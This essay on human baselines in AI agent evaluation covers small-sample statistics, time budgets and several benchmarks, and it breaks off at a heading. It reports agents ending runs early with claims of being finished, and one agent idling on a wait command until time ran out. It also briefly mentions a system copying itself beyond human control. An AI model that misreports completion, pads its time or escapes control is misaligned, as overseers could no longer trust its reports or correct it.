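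The missing tasks are the ones developers expect AI to help with most, so the experiment probably understates the benefit. With AI, tasks took returning developers an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

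Benchmark baselines avoid part of this problem because the researchers choose the tasks, but they still depend on who agrees to take part. People willing to spend eight hours without AI may never have come to rely on it, or may need the money, and these two groups could differ in speed.

People who have grown used to AI may also have become slower without it. *cyborg evals*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, compares present-day engineers to steel made after the first nuclear tests, which is too radioactive for some sensitive instruments. In its example, a task that took an engineer eight hours in 2024 now takes 20. If that were typical, new baselines would make tasks look two and a half times as long as old ones did, and would lengthen the measured time horizons of agents that complete them.

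The figures of eight and 20 hours are only an illustration, and the post offers no measurements of the same tasks at both dates. Researchers could test the idea by giving tasks with existing human times to new baseliners under the old rules. They would need many tasks, since two people's times on a single task can easily differ by a factor of two and a half anyway. Recruiting developers who have never used AI would solve the problem only briefly, and as the post points out, such developers are no longer typical of the profession.

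METR is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones they dislike, but would lose the realism of work on their own projects. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce bias from developers choosing which tasks to include, but more people might refuse to join, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) instead asked people how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. It calls surveys useful because they are cheap, but flawed because respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

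### The argument against solo comparisons

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that the field should put much less weight on testing people and AI separately. Their reason is that benchmarks steer development, so if success means beating an unassisted person, AI developers will build substitutes for people. They expect this to widen inequality and leave people with less control, and they expect developers to neglect abilities that matter only when someone else is involved, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. They cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which making an AI system more accurate on its own could make the human–AI team perform worse.

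Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about programming in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. A pass rate does not show whether an agent understood what the user wanted, or whether the user could check its work. They point out that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the accepted human patches, even when success rates are high. Longer patches take more effort to review, which an automated score does not measure.

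Good evidence, including METR's merge study, supports the narrower claim that solo scores leave out much of what makes a tool useful. The claim that benchmarks steer research is harder to assess. Researchers plausibly work towards whatever benchmarks reward, but companies would have a financial reason to automate work even if every benchmark measured teams.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests as a fast, cheap screen for basic abilities, use simulated users for the next stage, and reserve studies with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They accept that people vary in how well they work with AI, which adds noise that a solo test does not have. This kind of difficulty can be serious. METR's second experiment had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and it still could not establish whether AI had made them faster. A baseline of five developers would have little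 chance of measuring a modest benefit.

Safety is another reason to keep solo tests. Kwa and colleagues motivate their work partly by the danger that a capable system could copy itself and adapt outside human control. Nobody would be working alongside such a system, so the relevant measure is what it can do alone. In misuse, by contrast, a person has the system's help. Kulveit and colleagues note that tests of whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon are already, in effect, tests of a human–AI team.

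For a first benchmark of teams, they suggest giving developers real issues from open-source projects under four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person working with AI in real time, and a person who hands work to AI and returns to it later. Researchers would measure how many issues were resolved, how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI, and whether their unassisted skill had changed afterwards. This design would allow all the comparisons described above, but it still requires developers to work without AI, which METR found increasingly difficult to arrange.

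*cyborg evals* proposes dropping the unassisted condition and comparing people who have the current model with people who have its successor. Such a study would be easier to staff and would show whether the new model is more useful. It would not show how either model compares with an unassisted person, and its baseline would change with each generation of models and with people's skill at using them.

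## What a handful of developers can show statistically

Even developers from the same well-defined group differ in skill, and each does better on some tasks than on others. The average of a few human runs therefore partly reflects who happened to take part and which tasks they attempted. How much this matters depends on the claim being made.

### From one run to eighty-two

One developer repairing the booking program from the instruction alone proves that the task is solvable, but gives almost no information about how often developers succeed. The exact 95% confidence interval for one success in one run is 2.5% to 100%, because even developers who pass only one time in 40 will sometimes pass on the first attempt.

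Five runs still leave the true success rate very uncertain. If four of five developers pass, the exact 95% confidence interval is 28% to 99%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, four or more of the five would pass only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, four or fewer would pass only 2.5% of the time.

Many papers instead use a textbook formula, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), a result about large samples. For four passes in five, it gives 45% to 115%. For five in five, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, although the exact interval goes down to 48%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each and known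 true success rates. The formula's intervals were too narrow, and even with 100 questions a "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the data themselves, also did badly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson method or a Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. For four passes in five, both give roughly 37% to 96%, which is narrower than the exact interval but still wide.

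Comparing developers with an agent is harder because both success rates are uncertain. Suppose four of five developers pass a task and an agent passes one run in five. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven if both had the same success rate. This probability, called the p-value, is about 0.21, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. With five attempts on each side, only results at least as lopsided as five passes to one or four to none fall below that threshold. In the original booking example, where three of four developers and 11 of 20 agent runs passed, the p-value is 0.61.

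Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples. Their Bayesian method gives a 96% probability that the developers in the four-to-one example have the higher success rate. That is reasonable evidence that the developers do better, but the 95% interval for the size of their lead runs from slightly below zero to more than 80 percentage points.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a standard formula for the number of runs needed to reach a given power. For 80% power to distinguish success rates of 60% and 80%, a study needs about 82 independent runs per group. With five runs per group, Fisher's test would detect that difference only about 3% of the time.

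Extra agent runs are cheap, but they can make up for a shortage of human runs only up to a point. Even if a benchmark's creators knew that the agent's success rate was exactly 60%, they would need about 42 human runs to show that a human success rate of 80% was higher. At four hours a run and $100 an hour, those runs would cost $16,800. If all the runs were on a single task, they would also require 42 different developers.

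A few runs can often detect a large difference. If developers pass 95% of the time and an agent passes 10% of the time, five runs on each side detect the difference about 83% of the time. Researchers building a benchmark should therefore decide in advance how large a difference they need to detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of statistical power in language research, recommends this for any study that collects human judgements, and expects that most will need more people and more items than is usual in the field. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks researchers to report how they chose the sample size and the number of runs, and the smallest effect they could detect.

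### People and tasks as separate sources of error

The figure of 82 is based on the assumption that runs are independent. But runs by the same developer all depend on her skill, and runs on the same task all depend on its difficulty.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of such grouping on tests for language models. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. The standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the answers as independent and 1.34 points, about three times as large, when he allowed for the grouping. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only 10%. The correction depends on how similar the results within each group are, so no single multiplier works for every test.

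In a human baseline, all the runs by one person form such a group. The library by Chandrahas resamples whole groups. With two people, however, every resample contains either one person twice or both people once, so the interval can never extend beyond the two people's averages. Two people chosen at random fall on opposite sides of the median only half the time, so an interval labelled 95% would contain the median developer's score in about half of studies. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem with Miller's correction for groups when there were few data. They found that only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals of the right width.

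For a baseline in which every person attempts every task, a formula shows how much each source of variation contributes to the uncertainty. With np people and nt tasks, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

Var(mean) = σp²/np + σt²/nt + σe²/(np·nt)

Here σp is the standard deviation of ability between people, σt is the standard deviation of difficulty between tasks, and σe covers variation from everything else, such as luck or a developer's familiarity with the tool a task requires.

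Suppose, only for illustration, that scores run from 0 to 1, with σp = 0.15, σt = 0.25 and σe = 0.20.

| People | Tasks | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 70 | 140 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 70 | 700 | 0.06 |

With two people, increasing the number of tasks from seven to 70 lowers the standard error only from 0.15 to 0.11. Even an unlimited number of tasks would leave it at 0.106, because adding tasks does not reduce the uncertainty from sampling only two people. Testing ten people on seven tasks gives about the same precision as testing two people on 70 tasks, with half the runs.

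A narrower claim needs fewer of these terms. If the claim is only about how developers do on these seven tasks, σt can be ignored. The agent's side usually has no term for people, because the claim is about one model in one harness, while the developers represent a larger group. Running the agent more times per task reduces only its run-to-run variation. In an example by Miller where success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third compared with one. Unlimited attempts reduce it by two thirds, and the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

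A comparison can also be more precise than either average if people and agents attempt the same tasks. A hard task lowers both scores, so subtracting one score from the other, task by task, removes much of the effect of difficulty. Miller calculates that this reduces the variance of the difference by a third in a simple case where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. Readers can make this calculation themselves if a benchmark publishes its human results for each task.

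### The AppSci-Bench baseline

AppSci-Bench publishes them, which makes it a good test case. The benchmark measures how well a model can build AI agents for businesses. The model questions a simulated business user (itself a language model), explores the company's systems, and writes an agent. The benchmark then scores the agent on cases the builder has not seen. The seven tasks include checking supplier invoices, reviewing contracts and handling airline bookings.

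For the human baseline, Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each task independently, and excluded the tasks' authors. The participants could question the same simulated user and explore the same systems as the agent. They had a soft limit of four hours, which differs from the agent's time limit. They could also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared the participants' scores with the average of three builds by the same model in AppSci-Agent, the benchmark's harness.

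The table lists the higher human score for each task first. The ± figures show the spread across the agent's three builds, and the last column gives the share of necessary requirements each participant got from the simulated user.

| Task | Human scores | Human mean | Agent mean | Human lead | Requirements elicited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 ± 0.38 | 0.27 | 92%, 92% |
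| Customer calls | 0.74, 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | −0.04 | 60%, 33% |
| Contract compliance | 0.66, 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.19 | 100%, 100% |
| Slides | 0.64, 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | −0.16 | 88%, 88% |
| Airline bookings | 0.68, 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.01 | 100%, 90% |
| Customer records | 0.70, 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | −0.05 | transcript lost, 100% |
| Banking support | 0.21, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.06 | 92%, 46% |

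On average, people lead by 0.04. If we treat the seven tasks as a sample of similar work, the 95% interval for this lead is about −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with a modest agent lead or a substantial human one. The sign-flip test, which the library by Chandrahas includes, points the same way. If people and the agent were equally good, each task's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Seven tasks allow 128 combinations of signs, and exactly half of them give an average at least as far from zero as 0.04, for a p-value of 0.50. (With only five tasks, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.06, so no result could be significant at the usual level.)

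The data support Srivastava and colleagues' conclusion that neither side is consistently ahead, but do not show that people and the agent perform equally well. If the true lead were 0.04 and tasks continued to vary this much, a study would need about 110 tasks to detect it with 80% power.

The invoice task accounts for nearly all of the developers' average lead, which falls to 0.002 without it. The agent's scores on that task varied widely. Their mean and spread would fit two builds that scored about 0.94 and one that scored about 0.28. If so, one poor build out of 21 produced most of the developers' apparent advantage.

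The paper also reports a strong correlation of about 0.81 between human and agent scores across tasks, which suggests that the same tasks are hard for both. With only seven tasks, the 95% interval for this correlation is about 0.15 to 0.97, so the true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. The correlation also depends heavily on the banking task, where humans and agents all scored poorly. Without it, the correlation is 0.46, and the interval includes zero.

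### How many people took part?

The paper does not report how many people produced the 14 human attempts. Two people may each have done all seven tasks, or 14 people may have done one each. The uncertainty in the human average depends on that number.

The two scores for each task imply a standard deviation of about 0.13 between attempts. If 14 different people took part, the standard error of the human average on these seven tasks is about 0.04. If the same two people did every task and the variation is entirely due to ability, it is about 0.09, more than twice the human lead. The interval of −0.10 to 0.18 would then be too narrow, because it is based on how the lead varies between tasks, and an unusually able pair would raise the human score on all of them.

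The same doubt applies to the clearest human advantage in the paper. People elicited 83% of the requirements on average, compared with 65% for the best model, Claude Opus 5, and 59% for Opus 4.8. The human average is based on 13 attempts because one transcript was corrupted. If the tasks are treated as a sample, the interval for people is about 66% to 100%. This only just excludes 65%, and it doesn't include the uncertainty in the model's figure. The elicitation results are better evidence of a difference than the scores, but two unusually persistent participants could account for much of the gap.

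Eliciting more requirements did not reliably lead to better agents. Both participants elicited every requirement in the compliance task, yet one scored 0.66 and the other 0.43. Across the models' builds, eliciting more requirements correlated modestly with a higher score on the same task (0.34). But the correlation was weaker and sometimes negative among models of similar strength, so Srivastava and colleagues attribute most of it to stronger models both asking more and building better agents.

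Even a precisely measured human lead would be hard to attribute to the participants, because they used Opus 4.8 in Claude Code while the agent used it in a different harness, AppSci-Agent. The benchmark also has results for Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code, including a stricter score that takes the worst of three builds for each test case. That score was 0.53 for compliance and 0.81 for invoices, and the model's average score must be at least as high. When both use Claude Code, the participants' lead over the model therefore falls from 0.19 to at most about 0.01 on compliance, and from 0.27 to at most 0.18 on invoices. These two tasks had the largest human leads, and much of each lead may be due to the harness.

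### The better of two people against an average

Srivastava and colleagues also report that the agent trails the stronger human attempt on most tasks (six of the seven). This comparison favours people because it uses their better result but the agent's average one.

The highest score among k runs, or best of k, tends to rise with k even when ability stays the same. If two people take a test and we keep only the higher mark, a lucky day for either raises the result, but an unlucky day for one often doesn't lower it. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected best of two is about 0.56 standard deviations above the average.

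Suppose people and the agent were equally good, with scores from the same bell curve. The better of two people would still beat the average of three agent builds about 71% of the time, or on about five tasks out of seven. Six is close to that number. The paper also reports that the agent scored at or below both human attempts on three tasks, where the same assumption predicts about two.

The choice of human score changes the apparent winner:

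| Human score used | People ahead | Agent ahead | Tied | Average human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of two | 6 tasks | 1 task | 0 | 0.12 |
| Mean of two | 4 tasks | 3 tasks | 0 | 0.04 |
| Lower of two | 2 tasks | 4 tasks | 1 | −0.04 |

The better of two developers' results can be the right measure if, for example, a company would have two developers each build a system and then use the better one. That result should then be compared with the better of two agent builds, chosen in the same way. The company would also have to identify the better system before using it, without the benchmark's hidden test cases. If the company would hire only one developer, the mean is more informative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a justification whenever the human figure is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's, which would cover comparing the stronger developer with the average agent build.

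The agent's average could also be biased, because the paper describes it as the mean of three *successful* builds, and leaving out failures inflates the score. In Claude Code, for example, one of Opus 4.8's three airline builds submitted nothing. If the other two averaged 0.6, the mean of all three would be 0.4, which is the score an employer who asks for one build should expect on average.

But the restriction seems to have made no difference in this baseline. All 42 of Opus 4.8's builds in AppSci-Agent produced something the benchmark could evaluate. The paper also reports averages that count unusable builds as zero, and for Opus 4.8 these match the averages in the human comparison on all seven tasks. The restriction would matter much more for a weaker model, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which often submitted nothing.

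### When a few people are enough

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a very small human baseline can be informative. The benchmark tests whether agents can operate individual parts of a web page, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable lists. Its 2,910 tasks take a person 4.8 seconds each on average. One person performed every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter attempt as the human reference.

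A reference from one person might reflect that person's habits, and choosing the shorter of two attempts favours people, as described above. To check for the first problem, the researchers had two more people attempt 278 of the tasks under the same rules. They chose these tasks before collecting the new results and included tasks for all 97 types of component. All three people completed all 278 tasks.

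The researchers then counted actions such as clicks and drags. The three people averaged 2.92, 2.90 and 3.14 actions per task, and any two of them used the same number on 71% to 84% of tasks. Each person's count was typically 1.05 times the median of the other two. Agents used 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as the human median on the tasks they completed, depending on the model and on how it viewed and controlled the page.

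The number of people in the variance formula is still tiny, but σp is small too, and 278 tasks keep the other terms low. The differences in success are also large. For instance, people needed an average of 1.7 actions to resize a table's columns, while agents succeeded at those tasks only 24% of the time. A fourth or fifth person would be very unlikely to reverse that result.

The agents' overall pass rates also changed little when their runs were repeated. Guan and colleagues tested four models, each with two ways of controlling the page, and ran every combination twice on the same 278 tasks. No pass rate changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied more. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, passed 52.5% of tasks in each run, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Such changes largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but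 when there are only seven, a single change can decide who appears to be ahead.

Three people still provide a poor estimate of how much people vary. With three values from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends to about six times the observed value. If people's action counts varied that much, some people would use about as many actions as the best agents, which use 1.27 times the human median. This is unlikely because a task that needs one drag leaves a competent user little room to be inefficient. But that argument depends on knowledge of the tasks, and it would not apply to a four-hour programming job.

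The result also covers only three people, all comfortable with a mouse and a modern web page, so it cannot show how a novice or someone with a motor impairment would do. Although the three took similar numbers of actions, they could differ more in speed or on harder tasks.

A pilot study can help researchers find out whether a handful of developers is enough. They could have three or four developers attempt the same few tasks, then compare the variation between developers with the difference they hope to detect. If developers' times vary by a factor of three and the expected gap with the agent is 20%, a handful of people will not be enough to detect it. A few may be enough if every developer finishes in a few minutes and the agent almost never succeeds. Because a pilot gives only a rough estimate of the variation, the researchers should plan the full study for more variation than they observe.

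## Unequal time budgets and what it means to match them

A human baseline also depends on how long people had to work, and whether people or agents score higher may change with the time limit. Anyone claiming that agents outperform developers therefore needs to specify the time budget as well as the group of developers.

### Why the curves can cross

Suppose each doubling of the time adds a fixed number of points. If t is the time in hours, a is the score after one hour and b is the gain from each doubling, the score is

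S(t) = a + b × log₂(t)

An agent that starts writing code at once might score 40 after an hour and gain 5 points each time the time budget doubles. A developer who spends most of the first hour reading might score 16 and gain 13 points per doubling. After two hours the agent leads by 45 to 29. After eight hours both have 55, and after 32 hours the developer leads by 81 to 65. The winner therefore depends on the benchmark's time limit, even though neither the agent's abilities nor the developer's have changed.

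*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found a crossing of this kind. It has seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips. People and agents received the same starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs (chips for training AI models) and a way to score their progress. The human data come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

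| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as often as the experts. Most of these scored close to zero, but a few were very good. On one task, both models found a solution that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

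The 32-hour human figure in the table is the best result from about four separate eight-hour attempts by different experts, so it does not show what one expert would achieve in 32 hours. The two-hour figure presumably comes from early in the eight-hour attempts. An expert who expected to stop after two hours would probably read less and submit something sooner, so part of the agents' fourfold lead may be due to how the experts paced themselves.

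Agents have improved a lot since then. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a time horizon of roughly 8 to 12 hours. Based on METR's curve, it should pass eight-hour tasks like these about half the time or somewhat more often. That prediction is based on the whole suite, so it cannot show where the curves for people and current agents would cross on RE-Bench.

The same caution applies to any benchmark with a single short budget. *K-Bench* (2026) gives agents one turn for each request from a scientist. It places its scores at the short-budget end of a curve like RE-Bench's and warns against reading them as the most the models could achieve.

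### Hours, tokens and dollars

To give people and agents the same budget, researchers have to choose a unit, and budgets that are equal in one unit are usually unequal in the others.

| Unit | What it equalises | What it leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The deadline | The amount of work done and its cost |
| Active working time | Hours of effort, without breaks | Working speed and cost |
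| Tokens | The amount of text that models process | The price per token; people have no equivalent |
| Money | What a customer pays | How long the customer waits |

An equal limit on elapsed time is easy to enforce, but it favours agents more on some parts of a task than on others. An agent writes code much faster than a person, yet both wait equally long for a model to train on the same machine.

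Active working time leaves out people's breaks, but researchers still have to decide whether waiting counts as work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tested how well people and agents could reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. The people worked part-time over four weeks and kept timesheets, and their hours included time when experiments ran unattended. Excluding that time would have made the people look faster, and the same rule would have to apply to agents that wait for a command to finish.

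Token counts are more useful for comparing models with each other, though even then they can rank models differently from cost. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 211 million tokens per attempt and cost about $105, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 89 million tokens but cost about $235. These costs exclude hardware, which can be a large expense when a task needs a GPU for many hours.

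The right unit for matching budgets depends on the claim. Elapsed time is appropriate for a claim about who can meet a deadline, and money for a claim about whom to hire. To measure the limits of ability, it may be better to let both sides work until more time no longer helps, without equalising their budgets.

Matching human and agent spending can also give the agent many attempts at a task that the human tries once. Suppose a developer charges $100 an hour and works on a task for eight hours, which costs $800. If an agent run costs $20, the same money buys 40 runs. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. But the customer still needs a way to identify a successful run, because one picked at random has only a 10% chance of being correct.

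A visible test helps to the extent that it separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. Suppose a test accepts every correct solution and a fifth of the incorrect ones. Then 10% of all runs pass and are correct, and another 18% pass but are incorrect. A solution chosen from those that pass is correct 36% of the time (10 out of 28). Buying 400 runs instead of 40 would not improve this figure, because the number of incorrect solutions that pass would grow in proportion. The developer could review the solutions herself, but at ten minutes each, the reviews would add about $17 to the cost of a run, and the $800 would cover only 21 runs.

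Cole and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of repeated attempts remains when the best attempt is chosen without the hidden scorer. On 21 of their tasks, they took eight attempts by each model and chose the one that scored best on the cases the agent could see. This gave about half the improvement that choosing by hidden score would have given, and about a third on software tasks. One in seven software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. RE-Bench mostly avoids this problem because agents can typically see their real score while they work.

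### The case for giving agents more

*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, a 2026 post by METR researchers writing as joelbkr, argues that benchmarks often understate what agents can do because they give them too small a budget. The researchers would let an agent work until its performance levels off or, where cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task. They had expected agents' performance on RE-Bench to level off quickly as the number of attempts grew, but it did not. Although single runs leveled off, a harness could start many short runs and keep the best one.

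One of the METR researchers' examples is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The benchmark's developer estimates that each problem would take a person a few hours, which would cost hundreds of dollars. An agent's run costs at most a few dollars. The researchers expect that recent models would do much better with a comparable budget, and might even reach the top of the scale.

They also cite PaperBench, where they say people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long and counted only the best of three attempts. The time difference is correct, since Starace and colleagues limited agents to 12 hours in their main experiment and the human result comes from 48 hours of work. However, on the same three papers, people scored 41.4% and o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 26.6%, a ratio of about 1.6 rather than 2.

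The fourfold difference in time also mattered less than it seems, because Starace and colleagues ran o1 for 36 hours as well. The model was ahead of the people at first but gained little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. On all 20 papers, extending o1's limit from 12 to 36 hours raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. The METR researchers accept that a shorter limit for agents may have been reasonable for the models of that time, but expect models from April 2026 to make better use of a larger budget.

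The best-of-three rule is a more serious mismatch. Eight people who had or were pursuing a machine learning PhD made three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, Starace and colleagues assessed the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue. The 48 hours therefore exclude the work on the two abandoned attempts, while o1's score on the curve is the average of three runs. The participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the baseline does not measure unaided human work.

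A time limit that suits one generation of models can also carry over to later studies. In *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), the researchers stopped PaperBench's standard agents after one hour because earlier results showed little improvement beyond that point. This saved money, but the same limit could hide gains that a newer model, unlike o1, could make after the first hour.

The METR researchers' other main example is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Agents had ten hours and one H100 GPU to improve a small model's score on a particular test. According to the METR researchers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stopped after about two to four hours. The paper broadly supports this, reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped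 within two to three hours and that GPT-5.1 Codex Max took about four on its default setting. GPT-5.3 Codex stopped even sooner, after an average of 53 minutes on medium reasoning and 99 minutes on high.

Rank and colleagues found that longer runs tended to score higher within each harness, and suggest that agents could improve their scores by using more of the time limit. But the correlation may partly reflect stronger models running for longer. Comparisons within one model give mixed results. The high setting raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8%, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 17.2% on high and 19.7% on medium, despite working almost an hour and a half longer on high.

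PostTrainBench has no human time to match, either. Its reference score of 51.1% comes from versions of the same small models that their developers trained for general use, with far more computing power. The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for the later Claude Opus 4.8 under the same ten-hour limit, so better models can close some of the gap without a larger budget.

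### Time that agents leave unused

A larger budget has little effect if agents stop early. When Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit, agents often stopped well before ten hours, and the researchers abandoned the experiment. Starace and colleagues also found that most models often ended their PaperBench runs before the 12-hour limit, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve.

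Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop early and told agents to work in small steps. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, a much larger gain than it later got from 24 extra hours. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. The new instructions may have suited one model and not the other, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of working longer.

More recent agents also leave time unused. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build customer-service agents from a company's records and told them they had eight hours. GPT-5.6 Sol took 48 minutes on average, a tenth of the limit, and scored 22.0% overall. Claude Opus 5 took 216 minutes, less than half the limit, and scored 23.9%. A reference solution by an expert who knew all the requirements reached 82.2%, so both agents stopped with plenty left to improve.

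Shi and colleagues count twelve builds that used half the time or less, but their averages imply many more. GPT-5.6 Sol's 53 builds averaged 48 minutes, so at least 43 must have finished within four hours. The twelve may come from a smaller set of builds that the researchers examined closely.

One agent submitted its work with 6.6 hours left, even though it had not asked the simulated client about 19 of the client's requirements. On tasks with such a client, builds in which the agent asked no questions averaged 0.16, while those in which it asked four or more averaged 0.50. The agents that asked more may also have been better in other ways, but more time is unlikely to help an agent that never asks about a requirement.

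Some agents can follow an instruction to keep working, though they don't always do anything useful with the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the original time limits, and asked each agent to attempt every task three times, working for a different length of time in each run. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable typically worked 1.9 times as long and Astra 12.1 times.

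They also read the records of 49 Astra runs that ended on time, excluding simple question-and-answer tasks. In 11 of them, Astra was still making progress near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful, and in 14 it had apparently finished and ran a command to wait until time was up. A benchmark that reports only how long an agent ran would count all 49 runs as full use of the budget.

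Asking agents to work for the longest time, typically 16 times the shortest, raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks. Astra's score rose on 23% of tasks, stayed the same on 64% and fell on about 13%. Each requested time was run only once, so some of the rises and falls were probably due to chance. The result also depends on the mix of tasks, because 52 of the 222 are exam-style questions on which extra hours are unlikely to help. More time can still make a large difference on a particular task. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

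These results weaken the claim that a longer time limit would raise most benchmark scores, but they don't refute the METR researchers' broader argument. An agent that stops early may still be capable of more, and a better harness might start new attempts or direct the agent to unfinished parts of the task. Benchmark developers should therefore report both the time limit and how much of it agents used.

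### How the limit changes the ranking

OWE-Bench's tasks have no pass mark, so agents can keep improving their solutions. The full time limits range from 4 to 18 hours. Cole and colleagues also tested six models with limits as short as 1/128 of the full time. All six scored higher with more time, but their ranking changed.

GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by ten points at the full limit. Each doubling of the limit added about five points to the GPT models' scores. The Claude models' gain per doubling grew from about two points at the shortest limits to about ten at the longest. Testing at only one of these limits could therefore have made either model look like the better engineer.

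An agent's stated time limit can affect its score even if the agent never reaches that limit. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 in some runs that it had four hours and in others that it had eight. With the longer limit, its score was 14.3 points higher on aircraft design (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges (3.6 to 10.5). Yet about four fifths of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and none of the four-hour runs reached its limit. Opus seems to have planned its work around the stated limit. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for the same time and got the same score on the aircraft task whether its stated limit was eight or 16 hours.

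Some researchers plot performance over time using snapshots of a single long run, as Starace and colleagues did for both people and o1. A snapshot two hours into a 48-hour attempt shows how far someone had got, but a person or agent with a two-hour deadline might have worked quite differently. To measure performance under that deadline, researchers need separate runs in which participants know about it from the start.

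Cole and colleagues also tested whether a fixed amount of time is better spent on one long run or two short ones. On five tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either worked once for the full limit or made two independent attempts at half the limit each. Of the two attempts, the one that scored higher on the visible cases counted. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 7.2). The difference would still have been 3.4 points if the better of the two shorter runs had always been chosen.

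On RE-Bench, some of the 2024 agents did best with many 30-minute runs. Newer models seem better at making progress late in a long run, although they were tested on different tasks. In OWE-Bench, a long run did clearly better on three of the five tasks and tied on the other two. On two tasks where the researchers tracked progress, the second quarter of the run added about nine points and the last quarter about two. Cole and colleagues also rejected tasks on which leading agents already scored highly, so the gains from extra time may be smaller in ordinary engineering work.

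In the $800 comparison, then, 40 runs at $20 may not be the best use of the money. Four runs at $200 or one at $800 might do better, depending on the model, the task and how easily someone can recognise a good result. For a fair comparison with a developer, evaluators would choose how to split the money using separate practice tasks, because trying every split on the benchmark and reporting the best would favour the agent.

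### Shortcuts under time pressure

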